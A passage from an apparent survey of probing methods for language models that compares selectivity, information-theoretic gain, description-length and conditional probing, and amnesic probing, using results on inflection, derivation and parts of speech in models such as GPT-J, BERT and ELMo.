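Several later studies use invented words to test what a model writes rather than what a probe can read. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) describes a plural test in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish, with words made by changing the first consonant of real ones. This resemblance to real words is a drawback, because language models often respond to an invented word with the inflected form of a common real one, according to a 2023 finding cited in *MORFES* (2026), a benchmark for Greek inflection. The benchmark therefore uses real but mostly rare words, for which a memorised answer is less likely but still possible.

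### Rules and analogies can give the same answer

Even perfect performance on new words would not show whether the model uses a rule or analogy. A rule has a condition and an operation, such as "if an adjective ends in *-ish*, add *-ness* to make a noun". It applies in the same way to every word that meets the condition, and using it no longer requires the examples it was learned from. A model that works by analogy still needs those examples. Given the invented adjective *friquish*, it would search for similar stored words, find *selfish* with *selfishness*, and copy the pattern. If all the similar words follow the same pattern, analogy and the rule always produce the same noun.

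In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024, published in PNAS in 2025), Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues looked for cases where rules and analogy predict different forms. They studied derivation, which makes new words, rather than inflection. English turns adjectives into nouns with *-ity* or *-ness*. Adjectives in *-able* nearly always take *-ity* and those in *-ish* take *-ness*, while those in *-ive* and *-ous* vary.

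They tested GPT-J, an older language model whose training data, a collection called the Pile, is public. This allowed them to train two much simpler models on word pairs from the same data:

- The Minimal Generalization Learner compares pairs of words, merges what they share into increasingly general rules, and applies the matching rule that has been most reliable.
- The Generalized Context Model stores every example and chooses the ending whose examples are most similar, in total, to the new word.

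Each simple model came in two versions, one that counts every word once and one that counts every occurrence. Hofmann and colleagues then invented 50 adjectives for each of the four endings, checked that none occurred in the Pile, and recorded which noun GPT-J assigned the higher probability across 12 prompts. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each simple model's choice matched GPT-J's.

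| Ending | Rules, words counted once | Rules, every occurrence | Analogy, words counted once | Analogy, every occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| *-ish* | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| *-ive* | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| *-ous* | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

The four models are indistinguishable on the regular endings. On the variable ones, the analogical model that counts every occurrence comes closest to GPT-J. For example, the rule models predict *-ity* for the invented word *pepulative* because they apply a rule for adjectives in *-tive*. But *pepulative* resembles *manipulative*, and *manipulativeness* occurs 1,544 times in the Pile against 26 for *manipulativity*, so the analogical model that counts occurrences predicts *-ness*, as does GPT-J.

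These results are less decisive than the abstract's "much better match" suggests. On *-ive*, the best analogical model is not significantly better than the rule model that counts occurrences. The evidence for analogy from invented words therefore comes largely from 50 adjectives in *-ous*. Even on those, the best model's choice differs from GPT-J's in three cases out of ten, with only two options to choose from.

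Hofmann and colleagues make a second argument using real words. They reason that if GPT-J formed *selfishness* by rule, its confidence should be the same for common and rare nouns of this kind. They measured confidence by comparing the probability of each attested noun with that of its unattested rival, such as *selfishity*. With all ten adjective endings they examined, including the most regular, GPT-J's confidence was higher for common nouns. They conclude that GPT-J doesn't use a rule for any of these endings.

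The frequency effect is good evidence that GPT-J stores information about individual regular words, and it rules out theories in which the mind or model stores only the exceptions. It is weaker evidence that GPT-J has no rule, because a system that had a rule and also stored common words would be more confident about those words too.

The agreement on regular endings matters most for selectivity. English inflection is largely regular, so a model that stored every past-tense verb and labelled new verbs by their similarity to stored ones would label them much as a rule would. If similar words had similar representations, a probe on that model could also be highly selective. Because such a model would both memorise and generalise, evidence of generalisation is not evidence against memorisation. Li and Subramani's contrast between the two does not account for a model that does both.

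### Frequency, memorisation and generalisation in recent work

Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues measured memorisation and generalisation separately. They trained small transformers to inflect Spanish verbs, some regular and some with an irregular stem that recurs in certain forms. *Decir* ("to say"), for example, has the stem *dig-* in *digo* ("I say") and the subjunctive *diga*, but not in *dices* ("you say"). They kept the number of verbs fixed and varied the share of irregular ones. No test verb occurred in training.

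They then sorted the test items by the consonants at the end of the stem. A correct answer counted as memorisation if the combination of consonants had occurred in training, and as generalisation if it was new. The table gives the estimated probability of a correct answer.

| Share of irregular verbs in training | Familiar consonant pattern | New consonant pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.252 | 0.216 |
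| 50% | 0.627 | 0.740 |
| 90% | 0.754 | 0.450 |

Memorisation improved steadily as irregular verbs became more common, while generalisation was best with an even mix and then fell. A single accuracy score would have blended these two trends. The experiment also shows a limit of lexeme-disjoint splits, since the networks could still rely on memorised pieces of verbs even though every verb in the test was new. With rare or unseen consonant changes, the networks tended to use the regular pattern, and Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues conclude that they had not fully acquired the abstract one. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026), a follow-up on the same Spanish pattern, compares transformers with 107 Spanish speakers on invented verbs and reports that the transformers learned the pattern but none generalised it as the speakers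 did.

An experiment with an artificial language can distinguish learning a rule from matching frequencies. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) adapts for language models an experiment in which people learned nine invented nouns. In one condition, five nouns formed their plural with *-ka* and four were exceptions. A learner who has a rule adds *-ka* to every new noun, whereas one who matches frequencies adds it to about five in nine. In the original experiment, children behaved more like rule learners and adults more like frequency matchers. An inflection probe can't make this distinction because it labels forms it is given instead of producing them.

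### Are "rule", "abstraction" and "generalisation" interchangeable?

The three words make different claims, and each can be true without the others.

*Generalisation* means success on new cases, whatever produces it. The networks that Dankers and colleagues studied generalised from the length of a noun when forming German plurals. Nouns that take the plural *-s* are shorter on average, and the networks chose *-s* less often when the researchers lengthened a noun by adding another in front of it. The last part of a German compound generally determines its plural, so the added noun should have made no difference. The networks had learned a pattern that holds across many nouns but does not determine their plurals.

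An *abstraction* here means a feature shared by the model's representations of *walked*, *went* and past-tense *put*, regardless of spelling or neighbouring words. A model could have such a feature even if it learned each past-tense form separately.

A *rule* is a procedure that applies to any word meeting its condition, even if the word is rare or unlike known words. Evidence that a model has learned a rule has to come from how the model handles words, such as the forms it produces for invented verbs. A probe's labels don't provide this evidence.

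Li and Subramani's phrase "generalizable abstractions" combines two of these claims. Testing the first requires lexemes that were not in the probe's training data, and testing the second requires words whose spelling and context don't reveal the answer. High selectivity on a random split of ordinary text makes both claims more plausible than zero selectivity would, but it doesn't establish either.

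## Should a probe be penalised for memorising, and what are the alternatives?

Selectivity penalises a probe for its ability to memorise. In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues argued that this is a mistake, and that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is. They treat probing as measuring information, as information theory defines it.

### Why information theory favours the best probe

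Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a word's label $T$ takes the value $t$ with probability $p(t)$, its entropy is

$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and eight equally likely labels have an entropy of 3 bits. The conditional entropy $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains, on average, once we know the word's representation $R$. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing $R$ reduces the uncertainty:

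$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Pimentel and colleagues hold that probing is an attempt to estimate this quantity. Nobody can compute it directly, because the true probabilities $p(t \mid r)$ are unknown. But a probe supplies its own estimates of them, $q(t \mid r)$. The probe's cross-entropy $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the average of $-\log_2 q(t \mid r)$ over the correct labels, and it exceeds the true conditional entropy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

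$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The KL divergence is zero if the probe's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise. It follows that

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

In the English data that Pimentel and colleagues used, part-of-speech tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits, and their best probe on BERT has a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. BERT's representations therefore carry at least 3.38 bits about the tag. A weaker probe with a cross-entropy of 1 bit would give a lower bound of only 2.61 bits. Both bounds are correct, but the first is tighter, so the best probe is the one with the lowest cross-entropy.

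Hewitt and Liang ask whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has merely learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a "false dichotomy", because a probe can learn to predict labels from a representation only to the extent that the representation contains information about them.

### Three complaints about control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues also object to how control tasks work. They first argue that a control task removes the ambiguity of real language, because a word like *love* always gets the same label. This makes the control task rather trivial and unlike the task it is supposed to check. The criticism is fair, and it helps explain the negative selectivities for dependency edges.

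The second complaint is that selectivity favours probes that memorise badly, because the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table. But Hewitt and Liang want high accuracy as well as selectivity, and on part-of-speech tagging their more selective probes were almost as accurate as the others. The complaint is stronger for dependency edges, where making the MLP-1 probe selective lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points.

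Pimentel and colleagues point out that memorisation is part of knowing a language, since people have to learn words individually, and they ask why it should be penalised. But this argument moves from memorisation by a speaker or language model to memorisation by the probe. A speaker or model may well have to memorise words, but selectivity penalises the probe for memorising labels that a researcher has made up. A model could have memorised the past tense of every English verb and still support a highly selective probe, if it represented all those forms with a common feature.

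### Control functions and gain

Pimentel and colleagues do agree that probing needs a baseline. Instead of randomising the labels, they simplify the representation. A control function $\mathbf{c}$ turns each representation into something less informative, and the gain is the information lost:

$$\text{gain} = I(T;R) - I(T;\mathbf{c}(R))$$

The labels' own entropy cancels out, so the gain is also the difference between the two conditional entropies.

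Their control functions remove the context by replacing the representation of *love* in a particular sentence with a vector that is the same wherever *love* appears. The gain therefore measures how much the context contributes. They tried fastText vectors, which are built partly from fragments of a word's spelling, and one-hot vectors, which have one position per word form.

The true gain can't be negative, because processing a representation cannot add information to it (the data-processing inequality). But the estimated gain is a difference between two cross-entropies, and it can be negative if the probe on the full representation is further from optimal than the probe on the simplified one.

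Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain for multilingual BERT in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLP probes with different settings and kept the one that did best on validation data. The table shows the cross-entropy in bits for part-of-speech tagging, followed by BERT's gain over fastText on tagging and on dependency labels (the grammatical relation between a word and its head, such as subject or object). The gains are percentages of the labels' total entropy.

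| Language | BERT | fastText | One-hot | Gain, tagging | Gain, dependency labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.80 | −2.0% | 3.1% |
| Czech | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.5% | 4.1% |
| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 4.4% | 12.2% |
| Finnish | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.80 | −2.0% | 2.2% |
| Indonesian | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 | −0.8% | 8.6% |
| Korean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Marathi | 0.76 | 0.90 | 1.49 | 4.4% | 6.5% |
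| Tamil | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.57 | −3.5% | 1.6% |
| Telugu | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.93 | −0.1% | 6.2% |
| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −4.2% | 1.2% |
| Urdu | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 2.8% | 8.0% |

BERT outperforms fastText on part-of-speech tagging in only five of the eleven languages. It does better on dependency labelling in every language, but by 12% at most. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a word's form largely determines its part of speech, which makes tagging a poor test of how much syntax a model encodes.

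A one-hot vector identifies the word exactly, so in theory it contains at least as much information about the tag as the word's fastText vector. Yet the one-hot probe does worse in all eleven languages, presumably because it learns nothing about words missing from its training data, while fastText can relate them to known words with similar spellings. The gap between these two baselines is also larger than the gap between BERT and fastText in every language. The estimates of mutual information therefore depend heavily on how easily a probe can use each vector, although mutual information itself should not.

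### What a perfect probe would tell us

Pimentel and colleagues provide the best argument against their own advice. They assume that BERT never produces the same vector for two different words in context, which is very plausible for vectors of several hundred numbers. It is then possible in principle to work backwards from BERT's output to the sentence $S$. Applying the data-processing inequality in both directions gives

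$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))) = I(T;S)$$

The first and last terms are the same, so all of them must be equal, which means BERT's representations contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does.

The proof doesn't use anything BERT has learned. It would also apply to a network with random weights, as long as the network gave different sentences different vectors. A perfect probe would therefore score the same on a trained network, an untrained network and the raw text. With perfect probes, the gain would equal $I(T;S \mid W)$, the information that the sentence $S$ adds about $T$ once we know the word form $W$. This quantity is a property of the language, and Pimentel and colleagues accept that we can learn nothing about the representations from it.

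To learn about the representations, we have to limit the probe. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that BERT may make syntactic information easier to extract. They recommend that future work define ease of extraction precisely, but they don't attempt a definition themselves.

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) instead conclude from the same theorem that mutual information is the wrong goal. They compare an encrypted document with its decrypted version. Both carry the same information about the document's topic, but only the decrypted version is useful to someone without the key. BERT may similarly make the information in a sentence easier to use.

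They measure usable information with a theory called $\mathcal{V}$-information, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020. The researcher first chooses a family of probes $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is the cross-entropy of the best probe in that family:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[R](T)\right]$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, the measure equals ordinary conditional entropy. If it contains only linear probes, a network can create usable information by rearranging information already in its input. The choice of family is therefore a hypothesis about how the representation encodes the property. Pimentel and colleagues' advice to use the best-performing probe still applies within a family, since the best linear probe gives the best estimate of what linear probes can extract, but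 it doesn't help the researcher choose the family.

### Are selectivity and gain equivalent?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, try to reconcile the two sides. They start by rearranging the earlier equation:

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

A probe can have a low cross-entropy because the representation is informative, which makes $I$ large, or because the probe has learned the task well, which makes the KL term small. Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that Hewitt and Liang's dichotomy is valid after all.

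This is right about differences between probes, but it doesn't answer the objection. Suppose the labels have an entropy of 3 bits. A cross-entropy of 1.3 bits could mean that the representation carries 1.7 bits and the probe is perfect, or that it carries 2.7 bits and the probe fails to use one of them. But a cross-entropy of 0.3 bits is possible only if the representation carries at least 2.7 bits, however well the probe learns the task, because the KL term can't be negative.

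Zhu and Rudzicz also compare selectivity with gain. They measure selectivity as a difference in cross-entropy instead of accuracy, and show that it equals $I(T;R) - \Delta_{\text{task}}$, where

$$\Delta_{\text{task}} = \mathrm{KL}_{\text{real}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{control task}} + \text{constant}$$

The error in estimating the gain has a very similar form:

$$\Delta_{\text{function}} = \mathrm{KL}_{\text{real}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{control function}}$$

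Each error is small if the probe is about equally close to perfect in the real and control conditions. Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that the two methods are equivalent when the randomisation is done well.

That conclusion depends on control labels being independent of the representation. In Hewitt and Liang's design they are not, because the word form determines the label and the representation usually identifies the word form. The two formulas have the same form without independence, since the mutual information between control labels and representations is then another constant. But $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{control task}}$ measures how far the probe falls short of a perfect lookup table, which varies with both the probe and the representation, so it need not equal $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{control function}}$.

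The experiments are also less favourable than the paper suggests. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes on multilingual BERT with more than 10,000 combinations of settings and ranked them by selectivity and by gain. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish.

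These figures are better read as showing weak agreement between the criteria. Zhu and Rudzicz say the criteria "highly agree" because the figures are about as high as the correlations between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion, but those correlations are also weak, ranging from 0.06 to 0.18. Even switching from accuracy to cross-entropy reorders the probes almost completely, so a researcher who used selectivity to choose a probe would usually choose a different one from a researcher who used gain.

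### Counting the cost of memorising

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In its setup, Alice has representations and their labels, while Bob has only the representations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. The number of bits she needs is called the description length, or codelength.

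Without a probe, Alice needs $\log_2 K$ bits to send Bob each of $n$ labels from $K$ classes. With a probe, she needs $-\log_2 p$ bits for a label to which the probe gives probability $p$, so confident correct predictions take few bits. But she also has to send Bob the probe. A simple probe will do if the representations have a clear structure, but if the labels are arbitrary, the probe has to contain something like a list of words, which takes many bits to send.

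Voita and Titov calculate the cost in two ways. The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly:

$$L^{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\left[\sum_{i}\log_2 \frac{1}{p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is a distribution over possible weights $\theta$ that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, and $\beta$ is the distribution after training. The first term is the number of bits needed to send the probe, and the second is the number needed to send the labels $y_i$ given the representations $x_i$. Weights that can be imprecise take fewer bits to send, and the training method removes unnecessary units from the probe.

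The online code avoids sending the probe at all:

1. Alice sends the labels for the first 0.1% of the data without a probe.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe, from the same starting point, on those labels.
3. Alice uses this probe to encode the labels up to 0.2% of the data.
4. They train a new probe on everything sent so far, and continue with blocks that roughly double in size until Bob has all the labels.

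Suppose that the blocks end at the points $t_1 < \dots < t_S = n$, and that $q_j$ is the probe trained on the first $t_j$ labels. The total cost is then

$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S}\;\sum_{k=t_{j-1}+1}^{t_j}\log_2\frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_k \mid x_k)}$$

A probe that learns from few examples saves bits on all the later blocks. Memorisation uses more bits because knowing the arbitrary label of one word doesn't help predict the label of the next.

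Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech tagging task, using the default MLP-2 probe. The table gives accuracies in per cent and codelengths in thousands of bits. Layer 0 is ELMo's word vectors before they include any context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Variational, real | Variational, control | Online, real | Online, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
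| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 1, accuracy on the real and control labels differs by less than six points, but the control labels take more than five times as many bits to encode. With about 950,000 words to label, this is roughly 0.09 bits per real label and 0.49 per control label. The variational method also produces a smaller probe for the real labels. Training started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and cut them to 55 and 35 units for the real labels, and to 272 and 260 for the control labels.

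Layer 0 is the most interesting case. The probe is more accurate on the control task there, so selectivity is negative, but the real labels still have the shorter code. The real task has some ambiguous words that no probe can get right from a context-free vector. The rest of the real labels are easy to learn, however, while the control labels have to be memorised. (Voita and Titov write that control codes are at least twice as long as real ones. On layer 0 the ratio is 1.6 for the variational code and 1.7 for the online code.)

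Description length and selectivity also give different answers about which of ELMo's two contextual layers is better for parts of speech. Selectivity is higher for layer 2, where individual words are harder to recognise, but the real labels take fewer bits with layer 1 under both codes. Accuracy doesn't show which layer is better, since either can score higher depending on the random seed.

The real codelength has an important advantage over selectivity because it includes the bits needed to encode whatever the probe memorises on the real task. Selectivity relies on control accuracy, which measures how much the probe could memorise on a different task, where memorising is the only way to do well. Researchers using selectivity therefore have to infer how much the probe memorises on the real task.

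Voita and Titov report that codelength, unlike accuracy, is stable when they change the probe. They tried ten combinations of probe depth and hidden-layer size. On layer 0, accuracy was higher for the control task in eight of the ten, but the real labels always had the shorter code. On layer 1, the variational code for the real labels stayed between 82,000 and 85,000 bits, while the control code ranged from 468,000 to 648,000 bits. The choice of probe therefore affects the size of the difference but not its direction.

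### Measuring what a representation adds

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, whose paper has both Hewitt and Liang among its authors, developed conditional probing to deal with a weakness in ordinary baselines. Researchers often subtract a probe's performance on a baseline $B$, such as context-free word vectors, from its performance on the representation:

$$\mathrm{Perf}(R) - \mathrm{Perf}(B)$$

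Imagine a representation that records the part of speech only for ambiguous words such as *love*, and contains nothing about the others. It would score below the baseline because most words aren't ambiguous, even though it holds exactly the information that the baseline lacks. Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes:

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;R]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;\mathbf{0}])$$

The first probe receives the baseline $B$ and the representation $R$ side by side, and the second receives $B$ and a vector of zeros. The representation is no longer penalised for lacking information that the baseline already provides. When performance is measured by negative cross-entropy, the difference between the two probes estimates the usable information that $R$ adds to $B$.

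Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to RoBERTa with linear probes, using the model's layer 0 as the baseline. The table is calculated from their published cross-entropies, and all figures are in bits.

| RoBERTa layer | Tagging, ordinary baseline | Tagging, conditional | Dependency labels, ordinary baseline | Dependency labels, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.191 | 0.194 | 0.641 | 0.703 |
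| 4 | 0.219 | 0.226 | 0.841 | 0.873 |
| 8 | 0.207 | 0.227 | 0.835 | 0.868 |
| 12 | 0.175 | 0.219 | 0.722 | 0.784 |

With the ordinary baseline, RoBERTa seems to lose a fifth of its advantage on part-of-speech tagging between layers 4 and 12, but the conditional score falls by only 3%. The higher layers mostly lose information that was already available at layer 0, while the contribution of context remains. Conditioning removes only part of the decline for dependency labels, and it doesn't change the trend across layers for named entities or sentiment.

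On coarse part-of-speech tags, the first of ELMo's two contextual layers is ahead of the second by 0.04 bits with the ordinary baseline and by 0.02 bits with conditional probing. So part of layer 1's advantage did come from information in the word vectors, as Hewitt and Liang suspected in 2019, but layer 1 is still ahead without it.

Selectivity falls sharply if we append word identity to a representation. Conditional probing also solves this problem, because if the baseline already includes word identity, appending it again adds nothing and the conditional score stays the same.

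### Recent uses

Researchers still use description length. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) applies the online code to phonological features in models that learn how words change form. It uses description length rather than accuracy because a probe may be accurate even with random labels or an untrained network. It reports a compression score, the length of the code without a probe divided by the length with one. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses description length because ordinary probing results depend heavily on the probe's settings. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses a description-length probe to evaluate methods that highlight which parts of a context a model has used.

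Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, argue that the questions behind the 2020 debate have become more important since. They worry that a probe can always learn the task from its labels, so they test a language model without labels. They train the model further by reinforcement learning with random rewards, which contain no information about which answers are correct, and then measure whether it gets better at arithmetic.

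One experiment trained two versions of OLMo-2 on the same responses and random rewards. One version came from the end of its main training and the other from early in the next stage, which used more task-focused text. When both trained on responses from the earlier version, accuracy rose by an average of 0.6 points for the earlier version and 4.5 for the later one. The later version's best run reached 80%, but identifying it requires the correct answers, so the averages are safer evidence. This approach removes the labels that a probe could memorise, but it changes the model and measures what the model can learn to do rather than what its representations contain.

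### What would these measures report for lexemes and inflection?

Li and Subramani relied on selectivity, but the alternatives would work with the same representations and labels. Of these, mutual information would be the least useful for lexemes. Apart from a few forms such as *saw*, the word form determines the lexeme, so any representation that distinguishes word forms contains nearly all the information about lexemes. The gain over a word-identity baseline would be close to zero for any model, trained or not.

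For inflection, description length would probably lead to the same conclusion as selectivity in the middle layers, but a different one at layer 0. Inflection selectivity is close to zero at layer 0 in Llama-3-8B. At ELMo's layer 0, however, the real labels have a much shorter code than the control labels, even though accuracy is higher on the control task. If Llama's embeddings behave similarly, the apparent switch from memorising inflection to generalising about it would shrink or disappear.

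Lexemes are harder, because part of their cost has nothing to do with the model. The first time a lexeme comes up, Bob can't know which of the 7,848 labels Alice has assigned to it, however clearly the representation identifies the word. Alice has to tell him, and for the whole English list this takes at least

$$\log_2(7{,}848!) \approx 90{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

Doing the same for eight inflectional features takes about 15 bits. Sending all 54,816 lexeme labels without a probe would take about 709,000 bits, so no representation could compress them by a factor of more than about eight. The corresponding limit for inflection is over 10,000. A researcher comparing the two compression scores would therefore find lexemes more "memorised" regardless of the model.

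Comparing real lexemes with random labels avoids this problem but doesn't work in a language with one form per lexeme, such as the invented one with four nouns. There, the control task only renames the labels, which doesn't change how many bits they take, so the two codes would have the same length whatever the model had learned. Chinese should come very close to this. In Russian or Turkish, a shorter code for the real labels would show that related forms share something the probe can use.

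Conditional probing measures how much context adds to the word. For inflection, it probably adds a few percentage points of accuracy, judging by the small improvement between depth 0 and the middle of BERT-Base. For lexemes, the score should be near zero if the baseline is the whole word form, because that leaves almost nothing for context to add.

The lexeme score could be very high if the baseline were instead the last subword token's vector at depth 0. For many Russian words in Qwen2.5-7B, that vector is not enough to identify the lexeme, so conditional probing would attribute a large amount of lexical information to the higher layers. Much of that information would come from combining the word's subword tokens.

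Neither alternative can show how a language model stores knowledge. Suppose that one model has memorised the tense of every verb separately, while another computes it from the spelling, and both produce identical representations for every word in the data. The two models would get the same codelengths and conditional scores, because both methods use only the representations and the labels. In description-length probing, the "model" part of the codelength is the number of bits needed to encode the probe's weights, and doesn't include the language model's weights.

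## Does a selective probe show what the model uses or where it stores it?

If a probe predicts tense much better than it predicts arbitrary labels, tense can be decoded from the model's representations. Researchers often want to make the stronger claim that the model uses tense, meaning that its predictions would change if it lost this information. A still stronger claim is that particular weights store information, such as the fact that *walked* is the past tense of *walk*.

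Selectivity is evidence only about whether tense can be decoded from the model's representations. A researcher can calculate it without looking at the model's predictions or changing its weights. Suppose we add one number to every representation, 1 for past-tense words and 0 for all others, and make every later layer ignore it. A linear probe could then decode tense perfectly and would be highly selective, but the model's predictions would not change.

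Evidence that a model uses a property also doesn't show that the model stores it in its weights. For example, a model can infer the tense of *put* from *yesterday* and use that tense to choose the next words without having an entry for *put* in its weights.

### Decodable without being needed

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to classify whether the second of two sentences followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. From 392,702 training pairs, they kept 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied in these pairs, so representing it couldn't help the networks classify them. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kinds of network on an equally large sample of the full collection.

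Probes then predicted the tense of other sentences from the networks' representations. Guessing would score 50%, but accuracy was 78% to 83% for the networks trained only on past-tense pairs and 80% to 83% for the comparison networks. Results were similar for the grammatical number of the subject and object. Probe memorisation can't explain these results, because the words that indicated the label in the test sentences did not indicate it in the probe's training data.

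Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which were pretrained on other text. When networks trained on the full task started from random vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense fell from 75–84% to 60–63%. Accuracy was still above chance, even for networks trained only on past-tense pairs.

The researchers sorted the sentences with a parser whose tense labels matched the original probing labels only 89% of the time, so some sentences in other tenses were probably included. An experiment with artificial strings avoids this problem. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a *c* at random into half of the strings. A probe could tell which strings contained a *c* considerably better than chance, although the letter was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks kept less of this information.

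These were small networks that predate today's transformers, but the distinction still matters. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) studies whether language models represent paths that they don't take, and lists the gap between the information a probe can recover and the information a model uses among four principles of inference. One of its experiments also showed that a probe that identifies the chosen path can sometimes find the unchosen one by elimination.

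### Removing a property from BERT

A more direct test of use is to remove a property from the representations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from BERT's representations.
2. Remove the directions that the probe relies on from every representation.
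3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until a probe scores no more than a point above always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered representations to BERT's word-prediction layer and count how often it still predicts the right word.

If the probe relies on a single direction $\theta$, the second step replaces each representation $h$ with

$$h' = h - \frac{\theta^{\top}h}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\,\theta$$

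The weighted sum $\theta^{\top}h'$ is then zero for every word, so it no longer distinguishes one label from another.

Any large change to a representation might harm the model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. The table shows their results on ordinary text. The input included the words BERT had to predict, and its accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

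| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
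| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well from BERT, but removing this information did not harm the model's performance. Removing parts of speech did a lot of harm, far more than removing random directions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase boundary result alone shows that a probe can decode a property from a layer even when the rest of the network doesn't need it there. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

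The figures for dependency labels are much less informative than they look, because the method removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT-Base's representations, and removing 738 random directions harmed word prediction almost as much. Elazar and colleagues still count dependency information among the properties that matter for predicting words.

They repeated the experiment with the target word hidden, as it is in BERT's training. Removing coarse part-of-speech information reduced accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while removing random directions reduced it only to 54.6%. Accuracy fell most on grammatical words. It dropped from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners such as *the*, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns.

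In an appendix, Elazar and colleagues applied the same procedure to Hewitt and Liang's control task. When they removed the directions that a probe had used to predict arbitrary labels, BERT's word predictions got worse. They got less worse than when real properties were removed, but more so than when random directions were. This makes sense because a control probe relies on word identity, which BERT needs to predict words. Selectivity subtracts the control probe's score, but the model uses the information behind that score. Low selectivity is therefore not evidence that a model ignores what the probe has found.

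Decodability is also a poor guide to which layers matter. When the target word was visible, probes could identify coarse parts of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing this information had the greatest effect at layer 11. When the word was hidden, removing part-of-speech information had the greatest effect around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could identify parts of speech accurately only towards the end of the network.

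### Does BERT use grammatical number?

Word prediction draws on many kinds of information at once. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) uses a narrower task that a model can't solve without using grammatical number. BERT reads a sentence such as "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", and succeeds if it gives *goes* a higher probability than *go*. To do this, it has to use the number of *boy* and ignore the number of *keys*.

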